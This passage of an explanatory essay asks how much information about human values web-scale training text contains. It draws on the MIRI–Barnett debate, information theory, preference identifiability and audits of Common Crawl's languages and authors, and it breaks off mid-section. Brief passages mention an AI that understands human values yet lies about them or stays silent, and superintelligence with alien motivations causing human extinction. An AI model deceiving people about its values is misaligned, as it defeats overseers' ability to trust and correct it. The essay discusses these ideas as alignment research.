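# How much information about human values web-scale human text contains

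## The claim that human text already contains human values

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run it through trillions of words, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. This text is called the pretraining corpus, and the resulting model is called a base model. A base model can plausibly continue almost any document, from a recipe to a racist pamphlet, but it has not been trained to follow instructions or behave as an assistant. That training happens in the second stage, post-training, which is much smaller and often relies on people's ratings of the model's answers.

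Developers don't have to write out a full account of what humans value to train an AI assistant. Yet the finished assistants answer ordinary moral questions sensibly, and some researchers infer that the training text already contains much of what they needed to learn. If these researchers are right, their conclusion bears on an old worry that human values are too complicated for anyone to specify. The worry comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

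### Why values looked hard to specify

The best-known statement of the worry is a 2007 parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs, by any route physics allows. The device can't take instructions in English, but it has scanners and some pattern-matching software, so the person holds up a photograph of the mother and sets the device to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air.

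If the user rules out explosions, the mother might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each added condition still allows other bad outcomes, because the user cares about far more than where the mother ends up. The user also cares about her health and whether the rescue traumatises her, and would prefer that the family dog survive too, but would not trade her life for the dog's. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A description of all the judgements a person would make has a finite length, since a brain is finite, but he sees no reason to think it is short, and he denies that it reduces to a single good such as happiness.

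A human rescuer doesn't need any of this spelled out, and it would not occur to her to blow up the building. The Outcome Pump lacks that background and has no way to get it. A machine trained on the web seems quite different in this respect.

A later popular retelling, *value is complex and fragile*, applied the parable to advanced AI, arguing that a mind which did not evolve alongside ours "wouldn't know what not to do". This interpretation treats ignorance as the danger, and training a machine on enough human text would seem to remove it. Yudkowsky rejects this interpretation in a note he added to his essay in May 2024. He explains that the parable is about the algorithmic complexity of human values (roughly, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them). He thinks this complexity matters because we would have to get a superintelligence to want something that complex. He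 says he never thought a superintelligence would find human values hard to predict or understand.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That October, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4's behaviour should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

1. MIRI's researchers wrote for years about a "value identification problem": how to produce an explicit function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is, accurately enough for a machine to optimise it safely.
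2. They expected this to be hard, chiefly because human values are complex.
3. GPT-4, when a user asks, can say which outcomes are good and which are bad about as well as an average person. It also generally does what the user means, even where the literal wording would allow something else.
4. An average person's judgement is a fair standard, because the burning-building essay located the missing values in the wisher's own brain and not in some ideal moral theory.
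5. So a machine can learn something close to an adequate value function from human data, and developers can consult that function by asking the machine questions.

Barnett's conclusion goes beyond GPT-4's understanding of human values. He was impressed that anyone could query that understanding, since a system might understand human values very well and still lie about them or stay silent. If he is right, the complexity of value is still a reason not to write a value function by hand, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard alignment is once machines learn from data.

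He claims that GPT-4 is on a path towards an adequate solution to value identification, not that the problem is solved. He also does not say that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI thought an AI would fail to understand them.

The evidence for step 3 was informal. Barnett relied on what people could see for themselves when they talked to GPT-4, and did not test it against a sample of human judges. His argument also does not fully support the claim about text, because GPT-4 went through post-training before its public release. Its good answers therefore reflect both the pretraining corpus and human feedback. The feedback was much smaller than the corpus, which suggests that it mostly drew out something already there, but testing this requires experiments on base models.

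### The exchange with MIRI

In the comments under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's predictive model is different from getting it into the AI's preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He considers the first theoretically straightforward and the second theoretically hard. In his view, the complexity of human values makes the second even harder, because what must be instilled is large and intricate. He allowed that a good predictive model helps, but only as low-friction ball bearings would help someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett responded that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

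Another commenter offered a shorter summary of the disagreement, which Barnett accepted. The MIRI side holds that human values are a small target in a huge space, so no AI will come to care about them by chance. Barnett's side replies that a very short message can now point to roughly human values, such as a piece of code that queries GPT about what is good.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI was unimpressed by the shortness of the message. He pointed out that a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good is also short, and nobody thinks it makes a breakthrough on any part of the alignment problem. In his view, someone would have to show a specific way of using GPT-4 that makes such a breakthrough before it could justify much optimism.

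Several people thought the telephone analogy was a bad one. A stranger on the line lacks the context of the decision, could not absorb all of it if someone tried to explain, and thinks far more slowly than the machine that is asking. A language model's grasp of values has none of these limitations when the model is part of the system that decides. One commenter compared it to consulting a person as clever as oneself who is plugged directly into one's brain. Another added that older discussions at MIRI had pictured a machine built from abstract reasoning parts, which would work out human values only after its designers had fixed its goals. Designers who start from a language model already have concepts of human values before they choose the goals.

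That answer seems right about both convenience and timing, but it doesn't resolve Bensinger's challenge. If one component can report what is good, some mechanism must still make the rest of the system follow the report. The analogy also partly supports Barnett's claim, because it works only if a random stranger knows a good deal about what people value, as strangers do. Bensinger's complaint was about what one could do with that knowledge. Whether a system would act on the values it has learned is a separate question from how much information about them human text contains.

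The sharper disagreement about content was between Barnett and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Soares granted that GPT-4 could handle everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but denied that even good answers to dilemmas determine what is worth optimising for. Working out which futures would be good, he argued, involves much more than approving or disapproving of individual cases. Barnett responded that GPT-4 could identify what is worth pursuing nearly as well as ordinary humans can. Soares replied that ordinary humans cannot do this either, at least not directly and not in a form that one could give to a superintelligence. He thought sufficiently careful people might manage it indirectly, for instance by specifying a process of reflection instead of a result.

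When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and checking whether it produces the kind of indirect proposal that alignment researchers made later. He did not expect the next generation of models to pass, although he called this only a tangential test of the ability he had in mind. The proposal is unusually concrete for this kind of debate because it distinguishes repeating a moral idea from deriving it.

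Someone else on MIRI's side claimed more bluntly that human text lacks the goals one would most want in a powerful machine, such as corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction from its operators) or a preference for having little impact on the world. In their words, these goals "aren't in the training set because humans do not have those values". A quick reply was that people write about these ideas, so the concepts are in the text even if hardly anyone lives by them. Both claims can be true, because a corpus can describe a value thoroughly while containing few examples of anyone who holds it.

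Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central argument is that present methods of machine learning would give a superintelligence alien motivations, and that human extinction would follow. One critic replies that extinction does not follow logically from alien motivations, and also takes seriously the possibility that training on human material makes human-like minds the default. In that case, human writing would be a source of a machine's dispositions as well as its knowledge.

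### What "human values" might mean

Some of this disagreement comes from the phrase "human values" itself. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. The papers rely on "preferences" as a substitute, which the reviewers think risks reducing complex, culturally situated ideas to binary choices. Even "preferences" is ambiguous, because what people say they prefer often differs from what they choose.

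A stated preference is what a person says they value or would choose, while a revealed preference is what their actual choices imply. Someone may tell a pollster that privacy matters a great deal to them and then hand over an email address for a ten per cent discount. Idealised values are what the person would value after learning more and reflecting longer. The person in this example might decide on reflection that privacy deserves more protection than they gave it, or that they had never cared much about it and were only repeating what other people say.

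One participant in the 2023 exchange thought the two camps were talking past each other because they meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most commenters meant what people say when asked about their values, while MIRI's researchers meant something closer to "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. Barnett accepted part of this diagnosis but maintained that an AI built for limited tasks needs much less than the idealised version, and that for such an AI the progress was real. The same participant doubted whether the idealised version is coherent.

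How much information about human values text contains depends heavily on which kind of values is meant. It probably contains a lot about stated preferences, because much of what people write praises, blames, advises or complains, and a model that predicts such writing well must pick up much of what the writers profess. The main doubts are about whose statements the corpus includes and how faithfully a model reproduces them.

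The claim that human text contains human values is harder to support for revealed preferences, because most choices are never written down. Diaries, court records, product reviews and published statistics do record some conduct, but only what somebody thought worth recording. People who describe their own behaviour also have reasons to make it look better than it was.

Idealised values raise a different difficulty. No document could report them, because nobody has finished the reflection that would produce them. Text does contain arguments, confessions of error, and accounts of how and why people changed their minds. If the direction of human reflection is predictable from this material, a corpus might contain a good deal of information about where it leads. Soares's objection is in effect that such predictions would go wrong in subtle ways, and that small errors in a model of how people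 reflect would compound into large differences in the final result. GPT-4's handling of everyday dilemmas does not settle whether this objection is correct.

Any reader of the corpus, human or machine, also has to distinguish descriptive claims, which are about how things are, from normative claims, which are about how they ought to be. "Most landlords in this city keep the deposit" is descriptive, while "landlords should return the deposit" is normative. "Most tenants think landlords should return the deposit" is also descriptive, although it describes a normative opinion. Ordinary prose moves between these kinds of sentences without marking the change, and next-word prediction rewards a model in the same way for predicting any of them correctly.

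The claim that human text already contains human values therefore faces four objections:

- Text records what people say about their values far more fully than it records what they do.
- The authors of the corpus hold moralities that conflict with one another, and the corpus does not settle which of them a machine should learn from.
- Because descriptive and normative claims sit side by side in the same prose, a model may learn what is common and treat it as what is right.
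- Some cultures and periods have produced far more of the available text than others, so even a perfect summary of it would be a summary of an unrepresentative part of humanity.

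## When text can and cannot identify what people value

All four objections concern what people write down and why. A natural first reply is that a model trained on trillions of words will almost certainly learn what people value.

In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi argues that the amount of communication needed to align machines with people grows with the number of values at stake. In a 2026 forum exchange about this result, one participant replied that most of this communication could happen during pretraining, because a modern corpus holds about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store. This estimate is a useful starting point, but whether so much text helps depends on what the bits are about.

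### How much a corpus holds and how much a model keeps

Models read text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The participant assumed a corpus of 30 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token and eight bits per byte, that gives

30 × 10¹² × 4 × 8 ≈ 10¹⁵ bits.

This raw count is too high, because much of any text is predictable from the rest. A reader who has got as far as "the committee will meet on Tuesday at ten o'" needs almost no further information to supply the next word. A language model can compress text by using fewer bits for the more predictable parts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares a model built from old books with a modern one, the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The modern model needed 0.855 bits per byte for short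 descriptions of historical events. Ordinary web text may need more or less, so the figure is only illustrative, but at this rate the 120 trillion bytes of the corpus compress to about 10¹⁴ bits.

A trained model keeps only a small part of this. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured how much by training small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each dataset contained a known number of bits, and subtracting the number needed to encode the same data using the trained model gave the amount the model had stored. As the datasets grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters would hold about 29 billion bits, roughly one part in 3,500 of the compressed corpus, and a model with a trillion parameters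 would hold less than 4 per cent of it.

These are extrapolations, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of at most 20 million parameters, and the number of bits stored per parameter varies with the task. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 in an experiment on memorising random labels. At any of these values, the compressed corpus is thousands of times too large for an eight-billion-parameter model to hold.

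Models retain some kinds of information more readily than others. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, their models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace passage-specific detail with patterns that hold across many passages. This probably favours knowledge of common values, because praise and blame recur in almost every genre. It is probably less favourable to a small group's convictions if few people have written about them, because knowing those convictions helps predict little text.

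Informal estimates of the size of human values range from about 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, and some researchers suspect that values are much simpler. Nobody has measured the size, but even the highest estimate is smaller than the compressed corpus.

A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop a model from learning human values, though the model might still fail if the text contains too little relevant information. A corpus of random digits could fill 10¹⁵ bits and contain nothing about what people care about, and a trillion copies of the same opinion carry hardly more information than one copy.

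### What it means for text to carry information about values

Information theory gives relevance an exact meaning. Let V stand for what people value and T for the text. A learner who has read nothing is uncertain about V, and the entropy H(V) measures that uncertainty in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions, chosen as well as possible, that it would take to settle what V is. Write H(V|T) for the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. The mutual information between values and text is the difference between the two:

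I(V;T) = H(V) − H(V|T).

Suppose a learner starts with 1,024 equally likely candidates for V and the text eliminates all but four. Then H(V) is 10 bits, H(V|T) is 2 bits, and the text carries 8 bits of information about values, even if it takes trillions of bits to store.

For a learner that has already read one batch of text, T₁, a second batch, T₂, adds information about people's values, V, equal to the conditional mutual information I(V;T₂|T₁). This is zero if T₂ only repeats T₁, so a developer can double the size of a corpus without adding any information about V.

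Entropy needs a probability distribution over the things V might have been, which is awkward to define when there is only one human species with one history. Morris and colleagues had a similar problem with a single model and a single dataset, so they used Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the length of descriptions instead. K(V) is the length of the shortest program that outputs V, and K(V|T) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also consult T. No general method finds the shortest program, so nobody can compute these lengths exactly, but any successful compression gives an upper limit.

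Yudkowsky says that his burning-building parable is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, or K(V), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. The claim that human text already contains human values is better understood as saying that K(V|T), the length of the shortest such program when the text is available as input, is small. Both claims could be true, just as a novel takes millions of bits to write out but can be found by its shelf mark in a library that owns a copy.

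Training does not create information about values. A pretrained model M is the product of the text and some random choices that have nothing to do with V, so whatever it reveals about V must have come through the text. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality:

I(V;M) ≤ I(V;T).

The information that the text T and the model M jointly carry about V equals both I(V;T) + I(V;M|T) and I(V;M) + I(V;T|M). I(V;M|T) is zero because the model adds no information about V once the text is known. I(V;T|M) cannot be negative, so I(V;M) cannot exceed I(V;T). This holds even with a larger network or a longer training run.

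Developers also add information about values by filtering the corpus according to their own sense of what is worth learning and by using people's ratings in post-training.

The inequality also ignores how hard the information is to extract. Suppose a million people published their diaries encrypted with a strong public-key cipher, together with the public keys. A reader with unlimited time could try every possible private key, so in principle the files determine what the diaries say and the mutual information is large, but in practice nobody could read them. Morris and colleagues mention a measure, introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2020, that counts only "usable" information. It measures how much better the best predictor in some limited class, such as networks of a given size, can predict V with the text than without it.

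Usable information depends on the reader and, unlike mutual information, can increase with processing. Decrypting the diaries would add no information in principle, but it would make them readable. Pretraining may similarly gather regularities from billions of documents into a form that people can retrieve with a short question. Barnett's argument from GPT-4 was about usable information.

### Two societies that write the same things

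Text can be plentiful and on the right subject and still carry no information about what people value. Suppose a learner wants to know how many people in a society value honesty over gain, and has narrowed the possibilities to two:

- In the candid society, 70 per cent of people value honesty over gain, and everyone writes truthfully about it.
- In the boastful society, only 40 per cent do, but half of the remaining 60 per cent claim that they do.

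In the candid society, 70 per cent of people profess honesty. In the boastful society the share is also 70 per cent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). Each statement is equally likely in either society, so reading it does not change the odds. A learner that starts out thinking the two societies equally likely has one bit of uncertainty, and it still has one bit after reading a trillion statements. The mutual information between the statements and the type of society is zero, even though every statement is about honesty. Statisticians say that the two hypotheses are not identifiable from this kind of data, meaning that no amount of it could distinguish them.

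Many other societies would produce the same statements. If a share v of people value honesty and a share c of the others pretend to, this happens whenever v + (1 − v) × c = 0.7. For example, 10 per cent could value honesty while two-thirds of the others pretend to, or nobody could value it while 70 per cent pretend to. The share who value honesty cannot be above 70 per cent, as long as nobody who values it denies it.

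Records of what people do would settle the matter quickly. Suppose that valuing honesty over gain simply means returning a lost wallet, so that 70 per cent of finders return one in the candid society and 40 per cent in the boastful society. Each kept wallet then doubles the odds in favour of the boastful society (0.6 divided by 0.3), and each returned wallet multiplies them by about 0.57 (0.4 divided by 0.7). If the society really is the boastful one, an observed case yields on average

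0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.28 bits.

Reaching odds of 100 to 1, which a trillion statements could not do, requires log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. That takes about 24 wallets, or about 25 if the society is the candid one. Luck matters in a sample this small. If 15 of 24 wallets are kept, the odds are more than 200 to 1, but if 14 are kept, they are only about 60 to 1.

More text helps whenever the predictions differ, even slightly. If 71 per cent of people in the boastful society professed honesty instead of 70, about 19,000 statements would be enough to tell the two societies apart with odds of 100 to 1, and a web corpus could easily supply that many. This only works if the learner knows how much pretence to expect. If it has to estimate the rate of pretence from the same statements, it can usually account for the extra percentage point by adjusting that estimate.

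The usual reply is that real corpora contain more than people vouching for themselves. People also confess in memoirs and on anonymous forums, accuse former business partners, testify in court, and write news stories about returned wallets. In the boastful society, three in seven people who profess honesty are pretending, so its writings should contain more admissions of pretence and more accusations of hypocrisy.

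Such records help unless their own bias happens to cancel the difference between the societies. Suppose that newspapers in the boastful society are equally likely to report a kept wallet and a returned one. Returned wallets then make up 40 per cent of the reports, the same as their share of actual cases. In the candid society, theft is rarer and might make a better story. If newspapers there are 3.5 times as likely to report a kept wallet as a returned one, returned wallets make up 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 3.5) = 40 per cent of the reports there too. Readers then can't tell the two societies apart from the news stories, just as they couldn't from the statements.

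The tie would hold across a whole corpus only if every kind of record had a bias of exactly the right size. Memoirists, accusers and court clerks write for different reasons, so it seems very unlikely that all their biases would meet that condition. However, their biases are not independent. The same wish to look honest that makes people profess more honesty also makes them confess less, and it may affect which conduct people record.

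This reply seems to refute the claim that nothing about revealed preferences can be learned from text, but it doesn't show that a learner would estimate those preferences accurately. If most kinds of record had a moderate bias in the same direction, a learner could become confident that 60 per cent of people value honesty when the true figure is 40 per cent, and more text with the same bias would only make it more confident. We need measurements to find out how far people's words differ from their conduct.

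### Conduct does not identify values by itself

The wallet calculation relied on the assumption that returning a wallet shows the finder values honesty. But someone might return a wallet because there was a camera overhead. Someone else might value honesty but keep the wallet in a weak moment and regret it for years.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how deep this problem goes. They consider an observer who tries to work out what a person wants from what the person does. The observer has to infer two things at once. One is a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a score for how much the person wants it. The other is a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy π, a complete specification of what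 the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. Every possible reward function is still consistent with π. For any reward function R, one can define a planner that ignores R and outputs π, so nothing the person does can rule R out.

Scientists often face data that fit endless hypotheses, and they normally respond by preferring the simplest. The more surprising result in the paper is that simplicity doesn't help here. The authors measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates it. They then describe three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

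- The person wants nothing at all and acts by reflex.
- The person is perfectly rational, and all they want is to do exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational, and always chooses the action they want least.

A program that generates π needs only a little more code to state any of these. Every explanation has to generate π, so none can be much shorter than π.

A sensible friend's explanation would probably be longer. In it, the person has various wants, pursues them fairly well and makes characteristic mistakes, which the explanation has to specify. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for goods. Besides noting that anchoring exists, a full account would have to specify how strong the effect is and explain why it seems to be stronger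 for chocolate than for wine.

The sensible explanation also has an opposite, which reverses both the wants and the planner. Under this explanation, the person wants everything they actually want to avoid, and reliably fails to get it. It is about as simple as the sensible explanation and fits the behaviour just as well, but an observer who chose it would act directly against the person's interests.

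The proofs about the absurd and mirror-image explanations assume that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The paper only conjectures that the sensible explanation is longer, partly because centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple method for separating wants from mistakes.

Writing is a kind of behaviour, so the problem extends to text. In principle, someone could read a whole library as the work of people who hate everything they praise, but readers reject that interpretation because of assumptions they bring to the text. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what conduct is reasonable, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Observation cannot supply these assumptions, even when combined with a preference for simple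 explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's principle that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be without a further assumption.

With text, the assumptions that matter are about speakers. A weak one is that people who say they value something usually do. This rules out the mirror image but doesn't separate the candid society from the boastful one, because most people who claim to value honesty are sincere in both. An assumption that limits pretence rules out more. If the learner assumes that at most a quarter of those who don't value honesty claim to, it can infer from the statements that between 60 and 70 per cent of people do value it, which rules out the boastful society. The learner would have to get that limit from another source.

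It also helps to assume that people mislead mostly to look better, because an embarrassing admission then deserves more weight than a boast.

Text has an advantage over a record of behavior alone if we also assume that regret usually marks a mistake. Under that assumption, a man who writes that he kept someone else's wallet and has felt ashamed ever since gives evidence both of what he did and of his disapproval of it, while a video would show only what he did. People constantly judge whether one another's actions were intentional, lapses or misunderstandings, and they write many of these judgments down.

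People's claims to be honest do not show whether any of these assumptions is true, but novels, textbooks and advice columns describe at length how people make such assumptions. A model could therefore learn how people interpret one another, and a developer might only need to tell it to interpret people the same way.

An instruction to interpret people as people do would be much shorter than a list of human biases, but Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt that it would be enough. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. The instruction doesn't specify whose interpretations to follow, which is the second objection again.

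### Finding the values inside a model

The instruction to interpret people as people do is an example of a pointer, the extra information needed to pick out one thing from everything a model has learned. Predictive accuracy does not provide this information. One thought experiment in the alignment literature involves a simulation of several people that tracks every molecule in their bodies. It would predict everything they say and do, including every moral judgement, so in one sense it would contain their values completely. But the simulation consists of the positions and movements of molecules, and no part of it is labelled "values". Anyone who wanted a machine to promote those values would still have to specify which pattern of molecules corresponds to them. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest contains every tree without marking where one ends and the next begins.

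Researchers have found real neural networks in which a single unit, or a single direction in the internal activity, corresponds to "tree", although nobody designed them that way. The proposed explanation is that a network has limited capacity, so it can't track every leaf and instead keeps summaries, such as "tree", that help it predict other things. A person's values could be a good summary too, because they help predict how that person will act next year in a different city. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) associates the researcher John Wentworth with the related view that the structures networks learn may be features of the world and not just of a particular model.

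In the version of the argument that starts from the molecular simulation, there is roughly a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will represent human values in some simple way, but only about a 10 per cent chance that AI development on its current course will produce aligned systems by default. Values are harder to identify in a system than trees, partly because they are properties of people rather than objects. Nobody is sure what form a representation of values would take either, so a researcher might see one without recognising it.

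Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add a reason why the right representation might not be there at all. Two networks can perform equally well on their training data, compute their answers in different ways, and therefore behave differently in new situations. In the theory of Bayesian learning on which they draw, a candidate solution receives a score that is approximately

n × (average loss) + λ × log n,

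where n is the number of training examples, the loss measures how badly the solution predicts them, and λ measures the solution's complexity. The learner favours the lowest score. With enough examples the more accurate solution wins, but until then a simpler and slightly wrong solution can beat it.

Suppose, for illustration, that n is 10¹³ and that a fully accurate account of what people value has a λ 1,000 higher than that of a cruder account. Bayesian inference then favours the accurate account only if it reduces the average loss by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁹. If each error adds one unit of loss, a moral distinction has to matter about once in every 330 million examples to be worth learning. Rarer distinctions would fall below that threshold even though the text contains them. It is uncertain how well this describes real models, because developers don't train them by Bayesian inference,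 and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian inference and actual training can favour different solutions.

If a model already contains the right representation of human values, the pointer needed to select it could be very short. Choosing one item from a million equally plausible candidates takes log₂ of a million, or about 20 bits. The values themselves can still be complex. A model may represent "elephant" by a single direction, but the numbers that define that direction can't explain what an elephant is without the rest of the network. Experiments on how little data is needed to select a value measure the length of the pointer, not how much information the value itself contains.

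Short pointers can fail because some of the candidates are hard to tell apart. When a developer trains a model on people's ratings to pick out what people value, "what the raters will approve of" fits the ratings at least as well. The argument from the molecular simulation rests on the hope that there is a middle range, in which the ratings are good enough to point towards values but too noisy for the system to work out how the raters produced them. It comes with the caveat that such a range might not exist. The honesty example has the same structure, because a model of what people profess to value predicts their statements just as well as a model that combines what they do value with the right rate of pretence.

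Nayebi's result raises a different doubt, about whether a pointer to human values can be short. He models alignment as a conversation in which people and machines exchange messages until their expectations about each of M objectives approximately agree. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to M and to the square of the number of participants. This holds even if every participant is fully rational and cooperative and has unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that aligning a machine with all human values is intractable, and recommends smaller targets, such as corrigibility.

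The participant who estimated the size of the corpus thought that pretraining could change this. Human values might be large, complex and fragile, but anyone with the correct pointer might still be able to deduce almost all of them from the pretraining data. Developers would then have to supply only the pointer after pretraining. The response was that a pointer is only shorthand for a choice among a vast number of hypotheses, and nobody can write the shorthand until something has settled what all M objectives are. If pretraining settles this, the cost has moved to an earlier stage, where Nayebi's lower bound still holds. The participant accepted this, but replied that some bits are much easier to obtain in practice than others.

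Both of them seem to be right. Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives

H(V) = I(V;T) + H(V|T),

so every bit of uncertainty about values has to be resolved either by the text or by something else. Pretraining cannot reduce the total. But the authors of the web have already supplied I(V;T), and did so for their own reasons. Developers have to find only H(V|T), which may be a small fraction of the whole.

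That remainder is more than an address, because it must also supply information the text lacks. In the honesty example, the statements don't determine which of the two societies wrote them, so the pointer must supply that one bit. A thousand unrelated ambiguities of this kind would make the pointer a thousand bits longer, and somebody would have to know the answer for each bit. If the ambiguities had a common cause, the pointer could be much shorter, because a single rule about how far to discount flattering statements could resolve most of them. Nayebi's bound describes the worst case, in which the objectives have no such structure. Whether pretraining makes the pointer short depends on how regular the distortions in human writing are across topics and groups of writers.

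## What is in the text: authors, languages, genres and omissions

Researchers can check the text for some of these distortions before anyone trains a model on it. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected public web pages since 2008 and now publishes more than two billion of them about once a month. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64 per cent of 47 large language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. Developers seldom publish everything they train on, so audits of Common Crawl and a few open corpora are the best available evidence about the unpublished data.

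### Languages and their speakers

English was the main language of 40.6 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 collection, Persian of 0.70 per cent and Arabic of 0.65 per cent, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares slightly earlier page shares with each language's share of the world's speakers. Dividing a language's page share by its speaker share shows how well represented it is relative to its number of speakers.

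| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.17 |

German has about 21 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. English is less overrepresented than German or Japanese by this measure, because nearly a fifth of the world speaks it.

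These counts are rough. Common Crawl identifies languages with an automatic detector, which probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, according to *M-GATE* (2026). Other estimates differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.6 per cent in February 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts English at 20.1 per cent of pages on the whole web in its *www state of multilingualism*, with Chinese at 19.0 per cent and Arabic at 3.7 per cent.

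If the last estimate is right, these three languages appear on the web roughly in proportion to their speakers, and much of the imbalance comes from which pages crawlers copy. Common Crawl's crawler is more likely to copy pages close to the well-linked core of the web, and the organisation says that its data has "always been biased towards English content". In that case, better crawling could correct much of the skew, though it could not add text that nobody has put online.

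Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) report in *CommonLID* that most of the available training text in under-served languages is religious. One collection of Bible translations covers more than a thousand languages, but the translations share the same content, so they reveal hardly anything about how the speakers' values differ.

Governments supply much of the rest in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen pages in FineWeb-2, a large non-English training corpus, to state media outlets. The share is 1.0 per cent for Russian and 0.2 per cent for Chinese, which have more text from other sources. A model could therefore learn the values praised in a language's scripture and state media but little about what its speakers care about.

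### Who writes web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, using Common Crawl collections made between 2019 and August 2026, and ranked the sites by how well connected they are through links from other sites. The few hundred best-connected sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, hold 2.7 per cent of pages. Another 26.7 per cent are on sites in the middle of the ranking, where most universities, national newspapers, government bodies and established companies fall. The remaining 70.5 per cent belong largely to small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, including a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks lodge in Florida.

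A typical web page is more likely to advertise something than to contain moral philosophy or an opinion column. A dog-walking service's promise to be reliable and gentle is good evidence of what its customers want to hear, and weaker evidence of how it treats dogs. Counting pages by genre doesn't reveal the writers' age, sex or income, and people who publish nothing appear only as others describe them.

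Since 2022, language models have written a growing share of these pages. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors of machine-written text and corrected for their error rates, using pages from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, and that this share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 11.6 per cent on the best-connected sites and 27.5 per cent on the least connected, where small organisations and private individuals publish.

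He and Govindan (2026) found in *DeGenTWeb* that 20.9 per cent of sites in Common Crawl's collections from January to July 2026 consist mostly of machine-written prose. They regard this figure as a lower bound.

A page written by a language model mostly repeats evidence already in the corpus, because the model learned from older pages. It also reflects the preferences of the developers and raters who shaped the model in post-training. The person who publishes the page adds a little information by approving it. For example, choosing one of four drafts conveys at most two bits. A learner that treats such pages as independent evidence will count the same evidence several times and become too confident.

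Repeated recycling could also remove unusual views. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses simple models that predict each word from the few before it and then publish text for later models to learn from. If a word makes up a fraction p of the text and a model generates M words, the chance that the word never appears is

(1 − p)^M.

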